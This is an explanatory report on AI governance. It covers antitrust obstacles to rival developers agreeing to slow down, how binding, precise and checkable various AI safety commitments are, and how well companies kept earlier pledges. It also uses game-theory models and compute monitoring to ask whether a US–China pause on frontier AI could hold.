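In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but says Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei does not explain how he would find this out. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every developer took part. The answer would separate Amodei's worry about rivals from his other reasons for continuing.

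### Whether rivals may agree to slow down

Even if the companies trusted one another, an agreement to slow down could be illegal. American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge others under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. Courts could treat a pact to delay new models as automatically illegal because it would limit what customers can buy.

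Good intentions are not a reliable defence under US antitrust law. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. A public promise to slow down if a rival does the same could solve the companies' dilemma, but even this carries some legal risk, because the Federal Trade Commission has acted against companies for inviting competitors to collude.

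Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination would need government support. An article in Lawfare argues that fear of antitrust enforcement alone can deter cautious companies from cooperating on safety. It suggests that Congress could create safe harbours protecting specified kinds of cooperation, or copy the antitrust exemption that already lets companies share information about cyber threats. An exemption for sharing safety information would be easier to justify than one for agreeing to delay products, but it would do less to slow the AI race.

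Companies can arguably do a good deal without a new antitrust exemption. Each may slow down on its own, admit evaluators and publish the evaluators' findings. In *Antitrust-Compliant AI Industry Self-Regulation* (2020), the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe argues that courts could plausibly apply the rule of reason to a professional body's ban on building unsafe AI, though he does not claim that the ban would survive. The Defense Production Act is a more dependable route because it gives companies an antitrust defence for carrying out certain government-sponsored voluntary agreements. But the administration would have to sponsor a slowdown that Trump opposes. Without such protection, companies also remain exposed to private antitrust suits.

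A law that imposed the same delay on everyone would make an agreement unnecessary. In November, Amodei proposed making every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, with an exception for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he also wants regulators to be able to block training, internal use or release when the risk is unacceptable. He prefers capability thresholds to limits on computing power, but has not said where the thresholds should be.

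Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that such a law would depend entirely on the regulator's judgement and would protect established developers from newcomers. Antitrust law generally protects companies that lobby together for legislation, so Anthropic and OpenAI could campaign jointly for the waiting period. Agreeing to observe it before Congress acted would be much riskier.

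## Which commitments bind, and whether voluntary ones are kept

Anthropic can drop its 14-day wait at any time. If Congress enacted the longer wait that Dario Amodei proposed, every frontier developer would have to obey it or risk a penalty. People usually classify such measures as voluntary or binding, which leaves out how precise they are and how easy they are to check. A voluntary pledge can be more exact and easier to check than a law, which may be so vague that nobody knows who has broken it.

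### What makes a promise bind

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) offers a more useful scheme. It was designed for agreements between states, but it works for companies too. It has three dimensions. Obligation is how far a rule legally binds someone. Precision is how clearly it defines what they must do. Delegation is how much authority a third party, such as a court, has to interpret and apply the rule and to settle disputes.

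The dimensions can vary independently. The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water is legally binding and quite precise, but delegates almost no authority. Governments made moderately precise commitments in the 1975 Helsinki Final Act, on security and cooperation in Europe, but explicitly declined to make them legally binding.

Abbott and colleagues deliberately left how much a rule demands and whether anyone obeys it out of their definition. If compliance were part of it, nobody could ask whether legal form improves compliance. They also did not require a sovereign with the power to punish, because international law seldom has one. AI companies do operate under governments that can punish them, so it makes sense to also grade sanction, the penalty for breaking a commitment, and verification, which is checking by someone other than the promiser. These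 don't always occur together, since METR's team inside Anthropic can see a great deal but cannot fine anyone, and a regulator may be able to fine a company whose work it cannot see.

### Nine responses compared

Two of the responses in the table are sets of promises that companies made to governments. Fifteen companies made eight commitments to Joe Biden's White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in 2024. Sixteen companies, some of them also in the first group, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The state law in the table is from Illinois and requires safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The grades run from none to high and are as of December 2026.

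| Response | Obligation | Precision | Delegation | Sanction | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter (the 2023 pause letter) | None: signatories asked others to act | Medium: six months, with GPT-4 as the limit, but no measure of a model's power | None: nobody could settle disputes | None: signatories promised nothing they could break | None: they wanted a "verifiable" pause, but nobody had the job of checking |
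| A company's own pause (OpenAI, September 2026) | None: OpenAI could restart at will | Medium: it named the work that stopped but judged for itself when to resume | None: OpenAI made every decision | None: only its reputation was at stake | Low: the public had to rely largely on OpenAI's account |
| 2023 White House commitments | Low: a public promise without a legal duty | Low: no test of how much is enough | None: no body interprets them | None of their own | Low: only one of the eight requires public reports |
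| Seoul commitments | Low: a public promise without a legal duty | Medium: a deadline for safety frameworks, but companies choose their own danger thresholds | None: each company interprets its own framework | None of their own | Low: anyone can see whether a framework exists, but not whether staff follow it |
| 2026 White House accord | Low: a signed promise without a legal duty | Low: it asks for "robust" controls without defining them | Low: an auditor gives an opinion but no orders | None of its own | Medium: an outside auditor, but no duty to publish the findings |
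| Illinois audit law | High: a state statute | Medium: an audit is a definite act, but judging safety takes discretion | High: courts can interpret it | Medium: the state can enforce it, with far less reach than the EU | High: audits are compulsory |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | High: law in every member state | Medium: an exact computing threshold, but a general duty to reduce systemic risk | High: the European Commission and EU courts | High: up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Medium: the Commission can demand documents and test models, but need not do so routinely |
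| Pending bill (the FRONTIER Act) | None yet; high if it passes | Medium: exact size thresholds, but "acceptable" protection takes judgement | None yet; high if it passes, through regulators and courts | None yet; high if it passes, at up to $1 million per violation per day | None yet; high if it passes, through audits and inspections |
| Proposed treaty on superintelligence | None until states ratify it | Low: states have not agreed on a definition | None yet: states would have to accept a common authority | None yet: states usually have to retaliate by themselves | None yet: it would depend on rights of inspection |

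The accord and the FRONTIER Act show that measures with similar content can differ in legal force. Crowell & Moring note that the bill includes many of the accord's principles, such as strong internal controls and independent evaluation. A company could set up the same committee and hire the same auditor under either, but under the accord it could dismiss the auditor the next year without breaking any law.

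### Precise pledges and vague laws

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to work out how to control superintelligence. Few safety pledges have been as exact. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, and Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received its promised share. No regulator could step in, and the team had no legal claim to the hardware. If OpenAI had promised only "substantial" resources, nobody could have shown that it fell short. Even with an exact figure, outsiders learned of the shortfall only because insiders disclosed it.

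A company can also rewrite a pledge that has become inconvenient, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. To change a law, it would need the legislature to act.

American antitrust law has the opposite combination. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits conspiracies "in restraint of trade" but hardly defines them. Abbott and colleagues nonetheless rank this kind of law as virtually equal to a fully precise one, because courts have the authority to interpret it and have built up precedent. So even a law this vague can make AI companies wary of agreeing to slow down together.

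When no court or agency has the authority to interpret a vague rule, the people it is supposed to restrain usually interpret it themselves. A chief executive who signed the accord can decide what "robust" means, but if a state law used the word, the company would have to persuade a judge that its interpretation was right.

A precise rule is not always stricter than a vague one. Abbott and colleagues imagine drivers who normally travel at 50 miles per hour and take "slowly" to mean 10 miles per hour less than that. A sign that says "drive slowly" would bring them down to 40, while a limit of 55 would change nothing. Computing thresholds such as the FRONTIER Act's can similarly fail to bind a developer that stops just short of them.

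Most arms control treaties are binding but let a party withdraw if it judges for itself that extraordinary events have jeopardised its "supreme interests". A government that thought a rival was about to build superintelligence in secret would probably decide that this condition was met.

### How a promise can acquire legal force

A company doesn't have to promise anything about safety, but it can face legal action for a promise that misleads people. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business conduct. It covers both stated and implied promises about AI products, as Mint's *‘Everyone should be deeply suspicious’* explains. To prove deception, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must show that a statement, omission or practice was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, and that it was material, meaning likely to affect their decisions. The company's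 motive makes no difference, according to aicentral's *The Hidden Agenda*.

On 1 July 2026, the FTC proposed applying this test to the models themselves. Under the proposal, a company would deceive its users if it secretly trained a model to put ideological aims ahead of accuracy. Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, calls this "a fairly aggressive theory". It concerns political slant, not loss of control, but it shows that the commission already claims some authority over how companies train models.

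Under the proposal, a company could steer its model's answers as long as it clearly and persistently told users it was doing so. Deception law is likewise a limited tool for safety because it only requires companies to be honest about what they do. A company that finds a safety promise too expensive can stop making it.

Enforcement can also take years. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception under Section 5, but it can obtain an order and seek fines if the company breaks it. In 2011, Facebook settled charges that it had broken its privacy promises and accepted an order requiring outside audits for 20 years. In 2019, it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order.

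Promises to investors carry separate legal risks. In 2024, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) made two investment advisers pay a total of $400,000 over false claims about their use of AI. A company could face similar charges, or a lawsuit, if it falsely told shareholders that an independent auditor checks its models. American law protects many forecasts by listed companies if the forecasts come with adequate warnings, but it doesn't protect those made in a company's first public sale of shares. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore have particular reason to be careful about their promises while preparing to list.

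In 2025, an advisory committee recommended that the SEC require companies to disclose how their boards oversee AI, according to Crowell & Moring. If the SEC agreed, publicly traded signatories of the accord would have to describe that oversight truthfully. But securities law protects people who buy shares, so someone harmed by an escaped AI system would need a different basis for a claim.

Contracts can turn a pledge into a duty more quickly. Courts usually enforce a promise only if the other side gave something in return, and the accord does not mention anything the government gave the companies, so it is unlikely to count as a contract. But a bank that buys access to a model could require yearly proof that an independent auditor had approved the developer's controls, and could reserve the right to cancel without it. A government could do the same through its purchasing. A small customer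 would have little chance of getting such terms.

Legislators can also copy a voluntary promise into law. The Seoul signatories promised in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, and sixteen months later California's SB 53 required the largest developers to publish and follow them. Legislators may not have copied the Seoul promise, since some companies had published frameworks before it. The FRONTIER Act was already before Congress two months before the accord existed, so if either was copied from the other, the executives copied the bill and left out its penalties.

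### How far the accord binds its signatories

Nobody can enforce the accord in court, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, which also reports that President Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". The comparison is wrong because a constitution limits what even a government may do, and courts in the United States can strike down laws that conflict with it. Basu summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

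The commitment is better described as morally binding. In the text reproduced by The Western Journal, the signatories wrote that each company was "committed to doing this" whether or not the law required it. That is a clear promise, and people can fairly criticise a company that breaks it. Abbott and colleagues make a similar distinction for non-binding agreements between states. Other governments may protest a breach and respond politically, but they cannot make a legal claim.

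But moral pressure only works if people can find out about a breach, and the accord does not require any publicity, so a company could neglect it for years without anyone outside knowing. Crowell & Moring also point out that the obligation is worded as if it covered everyone who trains or deploys frontier models, although only six companies signed.

To enforce the accord against one of the six companies for never hiring an auditor, the FTC would have to show that the company had misled people. A broken promise does not always mislead, since the company might have meant it at the time. The accord also has no deadlines, so it would be hard to say when the company had broken it. Materiality would be less of a problem, because the FTC generally presumes that explicit claims and claims about safety matter to consumers. The case would be much stronger if the company advertised that an independent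 auditor had approved its controls when none had.

The FTC has already taken action against dozens of American companies for falsely claiming to take part in voluntary transatlantic privacy programmes, which set rules for handling Europeans' data. It could likewise act against a company that lied about complying with the accord, and an order settling such a case could require outside audits, as Facebook's did. But it could not make a company that was honest about its compliance keep the promise just because its chief executive signed.

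It is unclear whether the FTC would bring such a case. The agency is investigating AI developers for deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers. Lina Khan, who led it under Biden, advised treating reports of the investigation with "a huge grain of salt", because the current chairman has said that Trump alone decides what the agency does (ABC report reprinted in Formosa Deportiva, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses constitution signed by AI leaders to self-police*). In the same interview, she called self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026). Khan is a political opponent of the administration, but her doubt about the agency's independence is reasonable because the president signed the accord. State attorneys general could bring cases under their own consumer protection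 laws without his approval.

### Whether companies kept their 2023 promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 signatories on how well they had kept the 2023 White House commitments. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed in July 2023. Eight more followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same subjects came into force. Trump's repeal of Biden's executive order did not cancel the commitments.

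The commitments were too vague to score as they stood, so Wang and colleagues divided them into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on their wording. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, using only information the companies had published by 31 December 2024. They agreed on 75.6% of the 480 pairs of scores and settled the rest by discussion with their co-authors. The vague wording of the commitments caused many of the disagreements.

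| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Test models for dangers by attacking them, with staff and outsiders (red-teaming) | 3 | 35% |
| Share information about risks with other companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
| Protect model weights from theft and leaks | 3 | 17% or 23% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Mark or trace AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
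| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and risks | 7 | 64% |
| Research risks to society and empower safety teams | 4 | 55% |
| Use AI for society's greatest challenges and educate the public | 3 | 35% |

Companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple did worst with 13%. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off, so its score is not quite comparable with the others.

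The paper gives two averages for the security of model weights because it scores Palantir inconsistently. The other 15 companies earned 8 points in total. The average is 17% (8 of 48 possible points) if Palantir gets zero, which matches the abstract, and 23% if it gets all three points, as in the detailed results. Both averages are poor, and no developer of a leading model got full marks.

A company could score zero because of what it left unpublished, even if it had kept its promise. One indicator for weight security covered the companies' promise to limit access to model weights to people whose jobs require it. OpenAI and Microsoft earned the point because they described controls on access. Anthropic scored zero because it mentioned tools for managing access in its published policy but did not specifically say that they restricted access to the weights. The researchers found no relevant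 evidence for Adobe. Anthropic is unlikely to have let every employee copy its most valuable files, so its zero probably reflects what it published rather than what it did. Companies may also have good reason to keep quiet about security, and only the commitment on public reporting required them to publish anything.

The scores can also be too generous. Anthropic received all four points for marking audio and images because it did not make models that produce them. Without those indicators, it would have scored 20 out of 26, or 77%. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for positive steps even when a company's other actions worked against those steps. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with two child safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

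Some of the highest scores were for things that companies had other reasons to do. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, which also advertises the models. All 16 earned a point for joining a forum, because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. But only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, and only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their safety teams real authority.

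Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. The gap does not show that the forum made its members more responsible. Membership itself could earn a company two of the 30 points, which accounts for about 7 percentage points of the gap. The members were larger companies that built frontier models, so the commitments suited them better. Wang and colleagues found it odd, for example, to ask companies that mostly did not develop models to secure model weights.

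The study measures how closely companies' published conduct matched their promises, not whether the promises changed that conduct. A company that was already attacking its own models to find flaws in 2022 would get the same point as one that started because of the White House commitments. To distinguish such cases, Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories report publicly, perhaps six months after making a commitment, on what they have done differently. They also recommend that future commitments specify how much is enough and which companies each duty applies to. The 2026 accord added outside auditors and board committees, but its signatories did not adopt any of the three recommendations in full.

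### The Seoul commitments and company ratings

The Seoul commitments were easier to check because they included a deadline. Signatories promised to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025. Each framework was to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable and explain how the company would keep risks below them. Companies also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

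By March 2025, 20 companies had signed, and METR counted 12 that had done the simplest part of what they promised, which was to publish a framework. xAI published only a draft before the summit, then missed its own May deadline for a final version, which appeared in August.

Signatories had also promised to be open about how they applied their frameworks, which led to a dispute over Google. The company made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a report on its safety testing only weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was keeping them. The commitments did not specify when such a report was due or who should judge compliance, so nobody could settle the question. The promise to hold back an intolerably dangerous model is even harder to check, because each company sets its own thresholds and can change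 them.

Independent ratings cover more than any single set of promises. In the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of December 2025, a panel of experts graded eight companies. Anthropic and OpenAI received C+, Google DeepMind C, and the other five D or lower. No company got above D for its plans to prevent catastrophe or loss of control. The institute is a campaigning group with a stake in the results, though the panel assigned the grades.

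The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by Stanford researchers, measures only how much companies disclose. Its average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, but the researchers had changed the questions, so the fall is not a precise measure of how much more secretive companies became. Some of these researchers also worked on the White House study, which uses similar methods. Both projects published their ratings before the accord and the pauses of 2026, so the ratings can only show how companies behaved before those promises.

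### The chemical industry's experience

The chemical industry made similar promises more than thirty years earlier, and researchers had much better data for judging them. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. In polls, Americans blamed the whole industry, and the share with a favourable view of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the main American trade association created Responsible Care, which all of its roughly 180 members had to join. Its six codes contained more than 100 practices, on matters such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies.

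The codes required companies to work on goals such as reducing waste, but didn't set how much they had to achieve. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the result, signed by its chief executive, to the association. No outside check was required, and when King and Lenox examined the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), the association had not expelled any company for failing to meet the requirements.

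American law required chemical plants to report their toxic emissions whether or not they belonged to Responsible Care, so King and Lenox could compare members with non-members. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared a plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of its size and type. Companies that polluted more than others in their part of the industry were more likely to be members. From 1990 to 1996, members also improved more slowly than non-members. This difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant when they controlled for lasting differences between companies, so the safest conclusion is that they found no sign that membership helped.

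The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. The decline sped up after Responsible Care began, but mostly among companies outside the programme. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to companies that had not joined. Lenox gave most of the credit for the industry's progress to public pressure and greater efficiency, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King and Lenox's study explains only a small part of the variation in companies' progress, and members may have looked dirtier partly because they reported emissions more accurately.

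King and Lenox think poor performers joined because membership made them look like everyone else. After an accident, a member could also argue that it had followed accepted practice and so had not been negligent. Similarly, a victim's lawyer might cite the AI accord as evidence of what a careful developer should do, while the developer's lawyer might cite an auditor's approval as proof that the developer was careful. *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) adds that the damage from failed self-regulation often falls on a whole industry, not just the company responsible, so each company has a reason to let the others do the work.

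The accord is much like the original Responsible Care. It prescribes procedures but sets no limit on how often companies' models may break into other people's systems. Unlike the original, it requires an outside assessor, and six companies can watch one another more easily than 180 can. But AI researchers have no equivalent of the chemical emissions data. Wang and colleagues had to rely on what companies chose to publish, so they could not compare signatories' safety records with those of non-signatories. State laws on incident reporting may eventually make that comparison possible.

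Self-regulation can work better when a government stands behind it. After the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear power companies set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. King and Lenox report that it twice sent its assessment to the federal regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. The Duke Chronicle reports that by 2002 the association had replaced Responsible Care's codes with a new management system and introduced a mandatory security programme that outsiders had to verify. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says he believes the research helped bring about the reform, and cites a federal government report in support.

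### The case for voluntary measures

Voluntary measures can be adopted quickly. The accord went from a dinner conversation to a signing in five days, while the European Union took more than four years to get from its first proposal for an AI law to enforceable duties for general-purpose models. Because AI systems change within months, an imperfect promise may prevent more harm than a good law that arrives later. Voluntary commitments can also cover companies in several countries at once, as the Seoul commitments did for developers from the United States, China, South Korea, France and elsewhere.

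Voluntary commitments also leave room for experiment. Nobody yet knows the best way to audit a frontier model, and a law that prescribed one method could lock in a bad one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that voluntary measures let companies try different approaches and pursue goals other than minimising their legal risk. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, found that states, firms and activists often prefer less binding arrangements for similar reasons. Anthropic might have been slower to give METR such wide access if every finding could have led directly to a fine.

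A voluntary text can also become the basis for a binding one. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights was a statement of aspirations, and governments later turned much of it into treaties. International protection of the ozone layer began in 1985 with a binding but vague convention, and governments added detailed rules two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Countries that would have refused strict duties at the start accepted them after working together for a while.

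But a voluntary measure can give politicians an excuse to put off legislation, as the accord may have done. According to the Tuck School of Business, successful self-regulation relies on pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation, and usually on impartial checks as well. Trump's approach is therefore partly self-defeating, because his opposition to new laws weakens the threat that gives companies a reason to keep their promises to him. State legislatures, the European Union and the incoming Democratic Congress still provide some of that threat.

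## Whether a pause agreement could hold

No court can force the United States or China to stop training AI, so an agreement between them to pause would last only as long as each government preferred keeping it to breaking it. Researchers use game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, to work out when both governments would prefer to keep it. No states have agreed to pause AI, so the numbers in their models are assumptions, and the historical evidence comes from other technologies.

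### When cheating stops paying

The dilemma that pushes rival companies to race also applies to states, but under a pause, states would have to choose repeatedly whether to comply. A state considering cheating can expect its rival to respond later, and that may be enough to deter it.

Suppose a state gains *g* in each period in which it cheats unnoticed. After *k* periods its rival finds out and starts racing, which costs the cheater *L* per period compared with a pause that both had kept. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight the state gives to the next period relative to the present one. The state keeps the agreement if

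*g*(1 + δ + … + δᵏ⁻¹) ≤ *L*(δᵏ + δᵏ⁺¹ + …)

The left side is the gain before detection, and the right side is the loss afterwards. The condition simplifies to δᵏ ≥ *g*/(*g* + *L*).

This example uses three-month periods, a δ of 0.9 and the scores from the companies' dilemma. *g* is then 2 (8 − 6), *L* is 3 (6 − 3), and δᵏ must be at least 0.4. δᵏ is 0.43 after eight periods and 0.39 after nine, so the agreement holds if each state expects the other to discover cheating within two years. If cheating were worth 12 instead of 8, δᵏ would have to be at least 0.67, and each state would have to expect detection within nine months.

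If a cheater can win outright before anyone notices, it has nothing to lose afterwards and the condition for cooperation fails. A fixed end date also undermines the agreement, because nobody can punish cheating in the last period. Both states therefore cheat then, which leaves no future cooperation to protect in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. δ, the weight a state gives to future payoffs, falls if leaders expect the next government to abandon the agreement anyway, which is a serious problem for a country that elects a president every four years.

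### Whether self-interest could produce a moratorium

In a May 2026 preprint, Roussel and colleagues challenge the assumption, usually made by critics of a moratorium, that racing is in a state's interest whatever its rival does. In their model, a frontrunner and a laggard each choose once between racing to superintelligence and pausing to make it safe. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control, which would be catastrophic for both states. A state that pauses and still wins always keeps control.

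A safe win is worth 1. A safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, so when *W* is 1 the loser gets nothing. Loss of control costs both states *C*, which can be much larger than 1 because extinction may be far worse than supremacy is good. If its rival pauses, a state also prefers to pause when

*C* ≥ *Wq*(1 − e^(−*r*/σ))/*r* − 1

Here *r* is the 15% risk from racing, *q* is the state's chance of losing if both pause, and σ measures how uncertain the technology is. For two equal states with *W* at 1 and σ at 0.1, the threshold is about 1.6, so a catastrophe need only be about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good for a mutual pause to be stable. By a similar formula, a state would pause while its rival raced only if *C* were above about 8.9.

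Roussel and colleagues divide the possibilities into four "worlds". If two states are equal, both race when *C* is below 1.6 (Preemption), and each pauses whatever the other does when *C* is above 8.9 (Safe Harmony). Between those values, each state wants to do what the other does, so a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable (Trust). The fourth world, Subversion, requires a clear leader. If the frontrunner has an 88% chance of winning on equal terms, it pauses once *C* passes about 1.4, even if the laggard is racing. The laggard keeps racing until *C* reaches about 3.6, because racing is its only real hope of winning.

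In Safe Harmony, self-interest could "drive" countries towards a moratorium, as the paper's subtitle suggests. In Trust, which covers much of the range for equal states, self-interest can lead to a pause only if each government believes that the other will stop.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that a pause is perfectly safe. If a state that paused could still lose control later, pausing would be worth less. The result also depends on the estimated 15% risk from racing. If that risk is 5%, the threshold for a mutual pause between equal states rises from 1.6 to about 2.9. A smaller winner's advantage or more uncertainty about the technology lowers the threshold. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge leaving out third countries, elections, differing beliefs about *C*, and the possibility that the loser keeps building its own superintelligence after the race ends. They expect additional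 players to make a moratorium harder to sustain.

The paper also argues that governments increasingly see loss of control as damaging, citing expert statements, polls, the Bletchley summit and Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump had already revoked. The outcome in the model depends on what leaders believe, and the evidence about their beliefs is mixed.

### Why the time to respond shrinks

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks how long two rivals would willingly pay for enough monitoring to keep a pause going. In his example, a follower is six months behind a leader when both stop. If the follower secretly carried on, it would need 12 months to catch up rather than six, because at first 81% of its progress comes from absorbing the leader's advances. Since the leader has stopped, fewer of those advances are left to absorb as the follower gets closer.

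The leader has those 12 months to discover the cheating and restart. But companies keep installing chips during the pause, and Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. A secret programme that begins later starts from the same capability with much more hardware, so it catches up sooner and leaves the leader less time to respond, even though the visible gap between the countries hasn't changed.

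In the example, each of the two governments values survival at 1 and full control of advanced AI at 4. They share control equally unless one breaks away, so surviving is worth 3 with shared control and 5 with full control. Keeping the pause gives a 90% chance of survival but subtracts 0.2, so it is worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2, or 2.5. An open race is worth 0.6 × 3 − 0.8, or 1. Secretly advancing is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.8, or 3.2, if it succeeds, but only 1 if the rival finds out in time and races too. If the chance of timely discovery is 32%, cheating is worth 2.5 on average, the same as complying.

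Inspectors with less time must search harder to reach that 32%. Gan sets the initial cost of monitoring at an affordable level, and the cost rises as the catch-up time falls.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Value of the monitored pause (a race is worth 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
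| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

At month 18.9, the catch-up time is 6.9 months, monitoring costs 1.5, and the pause is worth exactly as much as a race. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but neither government would want to pay for them.

Gan says no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and control, so the 18.9 months is not a forecast. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8, while doubling it means the agreement never starts. If a government needs two months to restart its own programme, cooperation lasts only until month 10.9. Even at the 32% level of monitoring, a secret advance would succeed about two times in three, which a government worried about its survival might find intolerable.

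Gan's example also treats being overtaken for a while as a strategic defeat. If what matters is being first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field, the leader still gets there first after a three-year pause, and the follower has much less reason to cheat.

Gan disagrees with Roussel and colleagues most about how tempting it is to cheat. Gan assumes that a government does better by advancing in secret, if the other side doesn't respond, than by keeping the pause, partly because he puts the chance that such an advance ends in catastrophe at only 20%. In his formula, the temptation disappears if leaders put that chance above 34%. A warning that convinced both governments the risk was that high could reduce the need for inspectors.

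Greater fear can also weaken an agreement, because a state that thinks racing would be catastrophic cannot credibly threaten to race. In Gan's scenario where racing carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, the threat to resume racing becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation is possible from then until month 10.4.

### What this means for Plan A

The most detailed proposal for a long pause is *AI 2040*, known as Plan A, which Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project published in July 2026. It is a story about what governments should do, and the group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. They think people can delay superintelligence but not prevent it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, let AI advance under joint supervision, pause at the level of top human experts in 2035, and restart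 in 2040.

In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo describes four principles behind the plan: governments should buy time, make AI research fully transparent, spread access to AI widely, and keep the progress reversible in case the deal fails. During the pause, vast numbers of expert-level AI systems would work on making superintelligence safe while humans confined them to secure data centres.

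A pause of 60 months is more than three times as long as Gan's 18.9 months, but the comparison is rough because Plan A changes several of his assumptions. According to figures in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, total computing power would grow by a factor of 1.3 to 2 a year from 2034. It grows by a factor of four a year in Gan's example, so the response time should shrink more slowly under Plan A. Monitoring might also be cheap. Rodriguez and Cox report an estimate that the initial equipment would cost less than $10 billion and that monitoring would later add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

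However, Plan A would let China nearly catch up, and Gan finds that agreements between equals are harder to sustain. In his example, cooperation between equals lasts only until month 12.4 if a secret 12-month lead would be decisive, and never begins if a six-month lead would be enough. Requiring both countries to do the same amount of safety research, and checking that they do, would extend cooperation in his main example to month 25.5.

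Rodriguez and Cox report that the project's authors gave Plan A or something like it a 5% to 20% chance of happening, and that Kokotajlo saw roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it did. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, puts individual authors' estimates of the plan's chances at 3% to 15%. He also cites their estimate of a roughly 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years.

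Friedman's main objection is that the plan assumes the political transformation it most needs. The criticism is fair because the scenario has American leaders making only good decisions, and it is especially fair now, when Trump opposes slowing down and the new US–China dialogue has yet to limit anything. A contributor to the plan replies in *Introducing Plan A* that political change tends to happen in crises, so somebody should have a plan ready for one.

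### What an agreement would limit, and how inspectors would check

Computing power is the easiest part of AI development to limit, because it depends on expensive chips that only a few companies can make. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict the scale of training and ban dangerous research, but let people keep using today's safe applications. The proposal includes the research ban because developers could otherwise use better algorithms and data to build stronger models within the same limit on computing power.

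Inspectors could find most chips through sales records and the enormous power supply large data centres need. *Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate that they could locate 98.5% of existing chips. Governments would then move these chips to licensed sites open to the other side's auditors, and inspectors at chip factories would track new ones.

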